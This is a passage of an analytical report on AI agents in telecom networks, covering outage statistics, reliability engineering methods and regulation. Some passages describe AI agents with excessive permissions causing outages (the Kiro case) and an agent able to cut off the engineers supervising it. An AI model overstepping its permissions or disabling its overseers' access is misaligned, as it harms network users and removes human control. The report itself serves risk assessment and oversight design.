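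Ofcom attributes a significant part of this fall to the replacement of copper telephone lines. As customers leave the copper network, each failure on it affects fewer people and is more often below the reporting threshold. Some companies also changed the internal categories they use to decide what to report. They also credit real improvements, but Ofcom doesn't say how much of the fall these explain.

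Hardware failures made up 45 per cent of the British reports. Faulty software changes made up only 1 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in ENISA's register. Ofcom's count includes many smaller failures, typically a broken piece of equipment in one exchange, so the lower software share doesn't necessarily mean that British networks handle software better.

Another 25 per cent of reports gave no cause. In many of these cases the equipment recovered automatically or after a remote reset, so the company didn't have to supply a detailed analysis. As a result, when an AI tool fixes a fault within minutes, the register may not show that the tool fixed it or whether the tool also caused it.

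Ofcom proposed new thresholds for reporting outages in May 2026. Mobile companies would no longer apply their own definitions of a major failure, and would have to report, for example, any rural mast out of service for eight hours. In *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026), the law firm CMS expects the number of reportable incidents to rise. If it does, the rise will probably coincide with wider use of AI in networks, and people may attribute the increase to AI.

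American companies must tell the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about outages that last at least 30 minutes and exceed certain size thresholds. They have two hours to send a first notice and 30 days to send a final report. The FCC's form separates the direct cause of an outage from its root cause and contributing factors. In a case like Amazon's Kiro outage, a company could name the agent's action as the direct cause and the excessive permissions as the root cause. But the FCC presumes the reports are confidential, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* explains, so outside researchers can't use them to look for a trend.

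### The data-centre survey

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, asks operators each year whether they have had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. The share answering yes fell from 74 per cent in 2020 to 69, 60, 55, 53 and finally 50 per cent in 2025, as reported by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*. If an operator's years are independent of one another, the chance of such an outage in any single year fell from about 36 to about 21 per cent:

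chance over three years = 1 − (1 − chance in one year)³

This is probably the best evidence that digital infrastructure has become more reliable, because several hundred operators answered the same question each time. But AI can't have caused most of the improvement, because the figure had already fallen by 14 of the 24 points by mid-2022, before ChatGPT and the AI coding tools that followed it came into wide use. The decline has slowed since then.

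The survey's three-year figure is also slow to reflect an increase in outages. If the yearly chance of an outage jumped from 21 to 30 per cent, the three-year figure would rise only from 50 to 56 per cent in the first year. Some past year-to-year changes were larger than this six-point rise.

A second Uptime survey, from early 2026, covers failures in IT services more broadly. Network problems were the most common cause, named by 23 per cent of respondents, followed closely by power. Among those who had suffered a major network outage, 41 per cent blamed a configuration or change-management failure, nine percentage points lower than a year earlier. This drop is weak evidence that AI tools are helping, because only 122 people answered the question. If the previous year's group was about as large, a nine-point difference could well be chance. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that other causes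 may have grown.

They don't claim to know whether AI will raise or lower the figures. They think it may in theory reduce software errors but could equally introduce them.

### How often things break anyway

Submarine cables suffer about 150 to 200 faults a year, according to the International Cable Protection Committee. Most have little effect on users because traffic moves to other cables, as it largely did after the Red Sea cuts. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many websites, counted over 180 internet disruptions in 2025. Some were brief and partial, and others lasted days. The causes included cable cuts, power failures, storms, war, technical faults and deliberate government shutdowns.

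Both counts average three or four a week, so in almost any week a newspaper could find enough network failures to report a wave of them. Random events also cluster. If cable faults occur independently at a rate of 175 a year, about three weeks in a typical year will have seven or more, twice the usual number. Real faults cluster more than this, because one storm or one ship's anchor can damage several cables.

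Even a real surge in disruptions may have nothing to do with AI. Disruptions rose sharply in the first quarter of 2026, and Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) describes nationwide shutdowns in Uganda and Iran, as well as drone strikes on cloud infrastructure.

### Reading the week of November 2026

During the cluster of American outages in November 2026, Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Walker obtained both figures from Luke Kehoe, an analyst at the network-testing company Ookla.

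The figures are compatible because they measure different things. A report is one person's complaint, so a single failure of a popular email service can produce more reports than a dozen failures of small ones. News coverage may add more by prompting people to check their own accounts. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because air traffic controllers losing their radios doesn't generate complaints the way office workers losing Outlook does.

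Even if weekly outage counts vary only by chance, about one week a year will set a record by exceeding each of the previous 51.

The low monthly count is no more informative. If major outages happen independently at an average of five a month, about one month in four should have three or fewer, so the low count is not a reason to conclude that AI was making services more reliable. At the same rate, about six weeks a year would have three or more major outages, so chance would be an adequate explanation even if all three had fallen in the same week.

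These calculations can show that a cluster of outages could have happened by chance, but they can't rule out a common cause. If rushed security fixes broke several banks' systems, as Senator Warner's office believes, those outages were connected even if their number was normal. Only the records of each outage can show whether that happened.

### What operators report about AI

Phone companies have published results from using AI in their networks, typically the share of faults it predicted or the reduction in repair time. Outsiders can't check these claims against public outage registers. AT&T and T-Mobile send their US outage reports to the FCC in confidence, and ENISA removes the names of operators such as Deutsche Telekom from the data it publishes. The claims may be true, but the companies have spent money on AI and want customers and investors to approve.

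Average repair time is particularly easy to misread. If a company has 900 faults a year that take an hour each to repair and 100 that take ten hours each, the average is 1.9 hours. If AI prevents 600 of the short faults, the average rises to 3.25 hours, although customers lose about a third less service. If the AI instead prevents no faults but clears 1,000 trivial alarms in two minutes each, and the company counts these as repairs, the average falls to about one hour, although no customer is better off. Total customer-hours lost would show the improvement in the first case and no change in the second.

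A figure for the share of failures predicted is incomplete without the number of false alarms. If 50 masts fail in a month and the software had flagged 45 of them, the company can truthfully report that it predicted 90 per cent of failures. But if the software flagged 1,000 masts in total, more than 95 per cent of its warnings were wrong.

The reported recovery time after a storm depends on when the company starts and stops counting. If 90 of 100 damaged masts return to service within a day and the last one takes eight days, the company could defensibly report either one day or eight. Comparing recovery times from before and after the company adopted AI is harder still, because the later storm may have cut fewer power lines.

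A company should also say what the AI could do without approval. If an engineer had to approve every repair, good results are evidence for using the tool with an engineer, but only weak evidence for letting it act alone, since nobody knows how many bad repairs the engineer refused.

The Uptime survey provides some evidence from outside the phone companies, though it covers automation in general rather than AI specifically. When asked which investments had most improved resilience over the past three years, 53 per cent of data-centre operators chose monitoring and analytics and 36 per cent chose automation and controls. Nearly one in five respondents had suffered no IT service outage in three years, nine percentage points more than in 2024. Donnellan and colleagues think that automatic rerouting and better monitoring may have helped, but they warn that network automation also raises the risk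 of configuration errors and cascading failures.

These are operators' opinions about their own spending, and much of the automation is ordinary software that follows fixed rules. A phone company could produce much stronger evidence by turning on an AI tool in a randomly chosen half of its regions and comparing the total service lost in each half. The trial would need to run long enough to include some large outages.

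### Did AI-written code cause the outage?

Surveys of engineers and managers are another possible source of evidence, but the results depend on what "caused" means. Human error, for example, was the root cause of 19 per cent of the incidents in ENISA's 2024 register, but in the Uptime survey, 92 per cent of respondents said it had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and 31 per cent called it a major contributor. The two sources cover different kinds of outages, but much of the gap comes from asking about any contribution instead of the main cause.

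A question about AI-written code could produce the same range of answers. A broad definition would include cases in which an AI tool wrote the faulty line, suggested a correct line that an engineer put in the wrong place, or wrote a harmless part of a program that failed for another reason.

Survey results also depend on whether they measure the share of outages or the share of companies affected. Suppose a large company has 100 outages a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of involving a bug in AI-written code. The company then has an 87 per cent chance of at least one such outage during the year. A survey of similar companies could therefore find that nearly nine in ten had suffered an outage because of AI-written code, although 98 per cent of their outages had other causes.

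Even an accurate figure for AI's share of outages means little unless we also know its share of the work. If AI writes 60 per cent of a company's code and that code causes 60 per cent of the outages due to bugs, its code is as reliable as the rest. If AI writes 20 per cent of the code and that code causes 60 per cent of those outages, a line written by AI is on average six times as likely to cause an outage as a line written by a person.

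Readers should also check who paid for the survey and who answered it. A company that sells tools for testing code benefits from alarming answers, and one that sells AI coding assistants benefits from reassuring ones. A manager may not know which tool wrote a line of code, and the engineer who used the tool may prefer not to say. Uptime warns that answers to its surveys vary with the respondent's role.

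### The missing field

These statistics can't yet show whether AI has made networks more or less reliable, because the registers don't record whether AI was involved in an incident. AI has spread through networks in the same years that regulators changed their thresholds and operators replaced their copper lines, and without a record of AI's involvement, nobody can separate its effect from the effects of those changes.

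ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS V2 Manual*, the instructions for the EU's reporting system, has headings for the number of users, the duration, the root cause and the affected equipment, among other things, but none for AI. Regulators can mention AI in the free-text boxes, but counting those mentions would mostly show which officials had thought to include it.

The most useful addition to the form would be a question about the last change before the fault, and whether a person, ordinary automation or an AI system made it. If an AI system made the change, companies should also report whether a person had approved it. "Unknown" has to be an option, since otherwise companies will guess. A checkbox for urgent security fixes would help to detect outages caused by rushed patches.

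Regulators would also need to know how many changes AI makes in total. Suppose it makes half of all network changes and each is twice as likely as a person's to cause a reportable outage. With 29 faulty software changes a year, as in ENISA's 2024 figures, about 19 would come from AI and 10 from people. If AI were no worse than people, chance would still produce a split at least this unfavourable to AI about 7 per cent of the time. After three years the split would be about 58 to 29, which chance would almost never produce. A few years of records could therefore be enough to tell whether AI's changes are much more dangerous than people's, but detecting a difference of 10 or 20 per cent would take far longer.

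This would still measure only how often AI starts an outage. To find out whether fragile communications make the outage worse, the form would also need a question about whether engineers lost remote access to the equipment, and for how long.

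## How engineers and governments assess cascading risk

A phone company that is about to give an AI agent control of its routers needs to find dangerous failures beforehand, so it can't wait to collect years of outage records. Builders of reactors and aircraft have long had the same problem, and their methods also work for a phone network. But many of these methods assume that a part either works or breaks, and an AI agent can do harm without breaking.

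### Four kinds of dependency

An assessment usually starts with a list of what depends on what. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted dependencies into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit call this the most widely used scheme in homeland security.

- **Physical:** one system needs goods or supplies from another, as a telephone exchange needs electricity.
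- **Cyber:** one system needs information from another, as an AI agent needs traffic measurements.
- **Geographic:** two systems are so close together that one event can damage both, as when a backup cable shares a trench with the main one.
- **Logical:** any other connection, usually through people's decisions. If news of an outage at one phone company prompts another company's customers to test their phones all at once, they may overload a healthy network.

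An AI agent in a distant data centre adds several entries to a phone company's list of dependencies. The company needs the agent's commands, and the agent needs the company's measurements. Lewis and Petit also distinguish first-order dependencies, in which a user gets a service directly from a supplier, from second-order ones, in which the supplier needs something from someone else. The phone company knows that it depends on its AI supplier, but it may not know that the supplier rents computers from a cloud company whose data centre relies on the phone company's own cables. A cut in those cables would disable the agent that was supposed to route traffic around the cut.

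Logical interdependency is the most interesting kind for AI. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) quotes the original definition, which compares it to a "control schema" connecting decision-makers in two infrastructures that share no supplies, data links or location. The 2001 paper called these decision-makers "agents", and the definition fits AI agents well. Suppose a power company and a phone company each run a copy of the same AI model on their own machines in different cities. The two copies exchange no data, but they could still make the same mistake in the same unusual weather.

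Petit and Lewis found that analysts mostly study physical and cyber connections, and geographic ones to a lesser extent. Analysts rarely include logical connections, which they tend to lump under the catch-all "human factors". This gap matters more if companies hand decisions to copies of the same model. It may also be easier to fill for AI than for human managers, because researchers can repeatedly test copies of a model side by side.

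The list shows where a fault could spread but not how likely it is to reach each place, so a company with 300 dependencies still has to decide which ones to worry about.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the failure that engineers want to prevent and works backwards to its causes. An "and" gate means that all of the causes below it must happen, and an "or" gate means that one is enough. If the causes are independent, then

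chance at an "and" gate = p₁ × p₂ × …

chance at an "or" gate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose the failure at the top is "engineers can't reach the routers", which happens only when the management network and the out-of-band route are both down. The management network is down 2 per cent of the time. The out-of-band route is down if its line is cut, its power is out or its password server has stopped, and each of these faults is present 1 per cent of the time. The out-of-band route is therefore down about 3 per cent of the time, and both are down together about 0.06 per cent of the time, or about five hours a year.

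Now suppose that engineers need the same password server for both routes. The server can then cause the top failure by itself, and the engineers are cut off about 1 per cent of the time, or 91 hours a year, even though no part has become less reliable. Engineers look for such cases by listing the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the top failure. A set with only one event is a warning, because that event alone can cause the failure. An AI agent that is allowed to change the settings of both routes belongs at the same point in the tree as the password server.

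Fault trees can also cover a whole city. *Dependent Infrastructure Service Disruption Mapping (DISruptionMap)* (Schneider, Halekotte and colleagues, 2024) studies how an extreme flood in Cologne would affect health, transport and power services. It maps which services the water would disrupt directly, then uses a model based on fault trees to find the services that would fail as a result. Earlier methods that covered both steps needed so much data that few planners could use them, and the fault trees greatly reduced the amount. A phone company could adapt the method by replacing the map of flooded streets with a list of everything its AI agent has permission to change.

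A fault tree is limited to the events that analysts thought to include. They can add "agent sends a harmful command", but they also need a probability for it. The experiments with AI agents don't supply one, because researchers chose tasks that were difficult or dangerous, not representative of ordinary work.

### Two backups and one AI

The "and" gate is also misleading when its causes aren't independent. Engineers often correct for this with a single number, β (beta), the share of each part's failures that also affect the other part. If each of two backup links has a chance *q* of being down, then

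chance that both are down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If *q* is 0.01 and the links fail independently, β is zero and the chance that both links are down is 0.0001. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the chance is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures, so adding a third link with the same weakness would only lower the chance that every link is down from 0.0011 to 0.0010, whereas a third independent link would ordinarily make total failure a hundred times less likely.

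Having one AI system manage both links can raise β. Suppose two separate teams manage the links, and incorrect settings changes cause 40 per cent of each link's downtime. The teams never make the same mistake at the same time, and the tenth of downtime that the links share comes from other causes, such as floods. The company then gives both links to one AI system. Half of the AI's mistakes affect both links at once, because it applies the same faulty reasoning to each.

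| Who manages the links | Share of downtime with a common cause | Chance that a given link is down | Chance that both are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 10% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| One AI, with as many mistakes as the teams | 30% | 1.0% | 0.30% |
| One AI, with half as many mistakes | 25% | 0.8% | 0.20% |

Because the AI makes half as many mistakes, each link is down for a fifth less time. But both links are down together almost twice as often as before. A manager who checks each link's record separately will see only the improvement. With these numbers, the AI makes the company's backup worse if even 2 per cent of its mistakes affect both links.

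The company can keep most of the benefit by forbidding the AI to change both links on the same day. Staff then have time to notice a bad change to one link while the other still works. Ordinary software with fixed rules might also suit the second link better than another company's AI model, which could make the same mistakes as the first model.

β is hard to estimate. If a company has recorded 30 link failures and none of them affected both links, the true value of β could still be almost 10 per cent. A newly installed AI system has no failure record, and a new version of the model may make the old record irrelevant.

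### Surviving any single failure

A simpler rule, used for electricity grids and nuclear plants, is that the system must survive the loss of any one component. Grid engineers call it N−1, where N is the number of components. Engineers don't have to estimate probabilities to apply the rule, because they simulate the loss of each component in turn and check that the rest can keep working.

A network may pass the test of losing one link only if somebody acts quickly. In 2003, Italy's power connection to the rest of Europe could withstand the loss of the first Swiss line only if operators reduced the load on the second within about 15 minutes. A phone network that survives the loss of a link only because an AI agent reroutes the traffic depends on the agent in a similar way, so engineers should repeat the test with the agent switched off.

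Whether a network can survive the loss of an AI agent depends on what engineers mean by "loss". If the agent simply stops, the routers will probably carry on with their latest settings and the network will survive, but it will fail if the agent sends a harmful command to every router it controls. Rogers' network might have survived the loss of any one router, but deleting one filter brought it down in 2022. A useful version of the rule for AI agents would therefore require the network to survive the worst command each agent has permission to send. An agent that can change every core router at once would fail this test, however rarely it makes mistakes.

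The rule also doesn't cover combinations of failures. A network with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for engineers to examine by hand. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) describes a way to search for the worst combinations. In its model, an imaginary attacker chooses which assets to disable, and the network's operator then preserves as much service as possible while the failures spread. The method also applies to accidents, because the worst combination is the same whatever disables the assets. The study used data from owners and operators of infrastructure in Puerto Rico, where analysts were supporting the recovery from Hurricane Maria.

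But the worst combination may be extremely unlikely, and a company that spends its whole budget guarding against it may neglect a common fault. The search also assumes that a failed asset has stopped working, so an exchange that still runs but sends calls to the wrong place would need a different model.

### Unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is better suited to AI agents because it doesn't assume that anything has broken. It looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if the equipment carries them out perfectly. An analysis has four steps:

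1. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, such as people being unable to make emergency calls.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to which equipment, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask how it could cause one of the losses.
4. They ask why the controller might give such a command, for example because it has a false picture of the network, and design a safeguard.

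The third step considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. An analysis of an AI agent's command to withdraw a route might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the command when it shouldn't | It withdraws a link that looks idle but carries management traffic | Routers refuse to remove the last route that engineers use |
| The agent doesn't give the command when it should | It keeps sending traffic to a link that loses most messages | Routers test links themselves and stop using bad ones |
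| The agent gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It withdraws the old route before the new one works | The new route must carry test traffic first |
| The command's effect ends too soon or lasts too long | A route stays withdrawn after maintenance has finished | The withdrawal expires unless somebody renews it |

The Amazon outage of October 2025 fits the third row. One copy of a program applied a plan that had been correct when it checked but was out of date by the time it acted. Every part of the program followed its instructions, so a fault tree that included only broken parts would have missed the danger. To find it, an STPA analyst would have had to ask what happens if a plan arrives late. That question is easier to think of after the outage, and an analyst might not have imagined so long a delay.

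The diagram in the second step is probably the most useful part for a communication network. Engineers are controllers too, so the diagram has to show how their commands reach the routers and how alarms get back to them. If both travel over the network that the AI agent controls, the diagram will show that the agent can cut off the engineers who supervise it.

STPA gives no probabilities, so a company can't use it to judge whether a safeguard is worth its price. Analysts also have to answer at least 200 questions for an agent with 50 types of command, and each answer may differ between a quiet night and a major storm. An agent that writes its own scripts is even harder to analyse because it has no fixed set of commands. That is a good reason to give network agents a short list of permitted commands instead of an engineer's full access.

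### The 89 per cent figure

Governments and international bodies ask broader questions than a phone company's engineers, and they often rely on scenarios. The ITU report of May 2026, published with the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and the Paris university Sciences Po, describes scenarios for a solar storm, a heatwave and breaks in several submarine cables. In the heatwave scenario, a 14-minute power interruption exposes a faulty backup supply at a data centre, and the data centre takes 31 hours to recover. Ambulance services lose the system that shows where hospital beds are free. The health authority didn't know about the risk because nobody had consulted it when the system moved to the cloud 18 months earlier.

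In this story, the repair takes more than 130 times as long as the initial interruption. But the report describes the numbers as illustrative, so they aren't evidence of how much networks amplify failures. The story is more useful for suggesting questions to ask a real health authority.

The ITU report mentions AI only as a reason companies are building more data centres. It doesn't consider whether an AI system could start a cascade. The closest it comes is in the heatwave, when a phone company's traffic-management system, running in one of the overheating data centres, automatically slows the network down. An AI agent could easily do that job, and engineers would then need to know whether it could recognise that the problem was in its own data centre.

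The report says that up to 89 per cent of digital disruptions from natural hazards come from secondary effects, not from the initial damage, and attributes this figure to studies of "observed outages". But the figure comes from *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024), which used a computer model to simulate the disruptions from 700 historic floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries.

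Mühlhofer and colleagues also didn't study digital services separately. They found that in simulated floods and cyclones, cascades caused between 64 and 89 per cent of disruptions to basic services, counting healthcare, transport, communications and power together. An ITU conference session in July 2026 nevertheless repeated the 89 per cent as a fact about digital services.

The original result is still impressive. It implies that the total disruption was between about 2.8 and 9 times as large as the direct disruption:

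total ÷ direct = 1 ÷ (1 − share caused by cascades)

In nearly three out of four events, the disruption also spread beyond the area that the flood or storm hit. This is some of the best evidence that connections between services can greatly amplify damage. But the results of any such simulation depend on its assumptions about backups, because a hospital with a working generator keeps running during a power cut.

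This evidence also comes from floods and storms, not AI failures. Diakakis, Besiou and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme flood and storm impacts propagation*, found that energy, water and transport repeatedly started the cascades in the events they studied, while digital services were among the sectors affected. An AI agent's mistake in a phone network would spread in the opposite direction, from digital services to other sectors, so a ratio measured on floods could be too high or too low for it.

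### Britain's submarine cables

*Subsea telecommunications cables* (2025), from an inquiry by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, found that the country had "plenty of cable routes and good repair processes" for routine breaks, according to ISPreview's *Cross-Party Inquiry Finds UK Unprepared for Attacks on Subsea Fibre Cables* (2025). The committee was much less confident about deliberate damage.

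Coventry University (2025), whose researchers the committee cited, summarised the finding as a low likelihood of severe disruption but a high impact if it happened. One reason for concern was that a few new high-capacity cables now carry a critical amount of data. Suppose a country has ten cables. If each carries a tenth of the traffic, losing any two affects 20 per cent of it. If three cables carry three-quarters of the traffic in equal shares, losing two of those affects half, a difference that a count of cables would miss.

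When Parliament discussed the report, a member of the committee pointed out that data could take other routes, including through Ireland and mainland Europe, and that satellites could help in an extreme crisis, though with far less capacity (Hansard, *Subsea Telecommunications Cables*). The European Subsea Cables Association (2026) later told the committee that engagement and coordination had noticeably increased over the previous year. Because the association represents the industry, its letter is better evidence that meetings increased than that spare capacity did.

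The inquiry covered damaged cables but not mistakes by the systems that direct traffic between them. Intact cables are no help if an AI agent tells the country's main networks to stop using them. An inquiry into AI accidents would have to examine who can change the routing and how quickly someone else can reverse the change.

### Guidance on AI in critical infrastructure

Official guidance on AI, by contrast, starts with the AI system and covers the network around it in less detail. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security grouped the risks of AI to critical infrastructure into three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. Accidents belong in the third category. The categories help operators organise their risks, but by themselves they don't require a fallback or a person's approval. The guidelines were voluntary, and President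 Trump revoked the executive order that prompted them in January 2025.

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published much more practical advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work. Operational technology means computer systems that control or monitor physical equipment, such as pumps, dams and power stations.

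CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's results must become before they switch it off, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. They should also ask suppliers whether the AI can run on site or without a constant internet connection. If it can't, it will stop working when communications fail. This question is the closest the guidance comes to addressing fragile networks.

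Falling back on manual control works only if somebody still knows how to operate the system by hand. The guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose these skills, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine. The ITU report makes the same point about pilots, who now take special courses to practise flying without satellite navigation.

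CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may raise the risk of cascading failure by making actions depend more closely on one another. It also says that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

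If an AI agent proposes 1,000 network changes a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one carefully, the reviews take 33 hours a day, or more than four people's full working time. If a company assigns only one person to the job, that person will just glance at each change. It would be better to let the agent make harmless changes alone and have people review only those that could cut off many customers or the engineers themselves. The CSIRO review by Thapa and colleagues recommends similar limits on permissions, combined with a way to reverse changes.

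Approval also needs a working connection between the person and the equipment. If a network failure cuts that connection, the agent can't help unless it acts without supervision, so the operator has to decide in advance what it may do alone. For most network changes, the safer choice is probably to let it restore the last settings that worked and do nothing else.

In one of the guidance's smaller recommendations, CISA says logs should identify AI systems separately from ordinary users and machines. This could have helped after the Kiro incident. Companies would be less likely to record an outage caused by an agent as human error, and regulators could get a count of the changes AI makes, which they now lack.

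All of this is voluntary, and it may not cover the AI agents that matter most here, because the guidance is about equipment that affects the physical world. A phone company's generators and cooling systems clearly qualify, but its routers and DNS servers move information, so the company could reasonably conclude that the guidance doesn't cover an agent controlling them.

### The European Union's AI Act

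The EU's AI Act will impose legal duties but has a similar gap. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The preamble gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An AI agent that balances traffic to save money may not count as a safety component, although its mistakes could block emergency calls. A regulator could argue that it does, because the definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety, but companies won't know until regulators or courts decide.

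For systems that do count, the Act requires a risk-management process, automatic records and a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. The Act also requires robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a possible way to achieve it. A company might therefore comply by installing a stop button in a control room. Its engineers would have to ask on their own initiative whether the button would work during a network failure.

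The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents, and those reports could eventually fill part of the gap in the outage registers. But a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. Rogers restored its network in just over a day, so even an outage of that size might not qualify unless it also seriously harmed somebody's health.

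These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027. The delay gives standards bodies time to explain what companies must do. It also gives phone companies another year to install AI agents before the duties apply, and some of those agents will be hard to remove by then.

### Forecasts without a method

Some organisations also predict when a failure will happen. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, has forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its public announcement includes no probability or explanation of how its analysts arrived at the date, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

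The forecast is also less alarming than it sounds. The G20 includes 19 individual countries, so three years gives 57 country-years in which such a failure could happen. If the chance is only 1.2 per cent in each, the odds of at least one failure are about even. The chance in any one country over the three years would still be less than 4 per cent. Gartner could therefore be right even if such failures are rare, and a single failure would be little evidence of whether they were becoming more common.

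Scientists can check and improve a forecast more easily when its method is published. According to the ITU report, estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm in the next decade range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent, depending on the statistical model. Other scientists can see which data and assumptions produced each estimate, so they can debate the assumptions and update the estimate when they learn more. They can't do this with Gartner's forecast because its method isn't published, so they can only wait to see whether it comes true.

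Waiting may not settle whether Gartner's forecast is right. If an AI agent blocked emergency calls in one Australian state for 14 hours while ordinary calls went through, some people would call this a shutdown of critical infrastructure and others a partial fault. The company might blame the engineer who set the agent's permissions, as Amazon did. To make the forecast testable, Gartner would have to specify how large and how long a shutdown must be, and who decides whether AI caused it.
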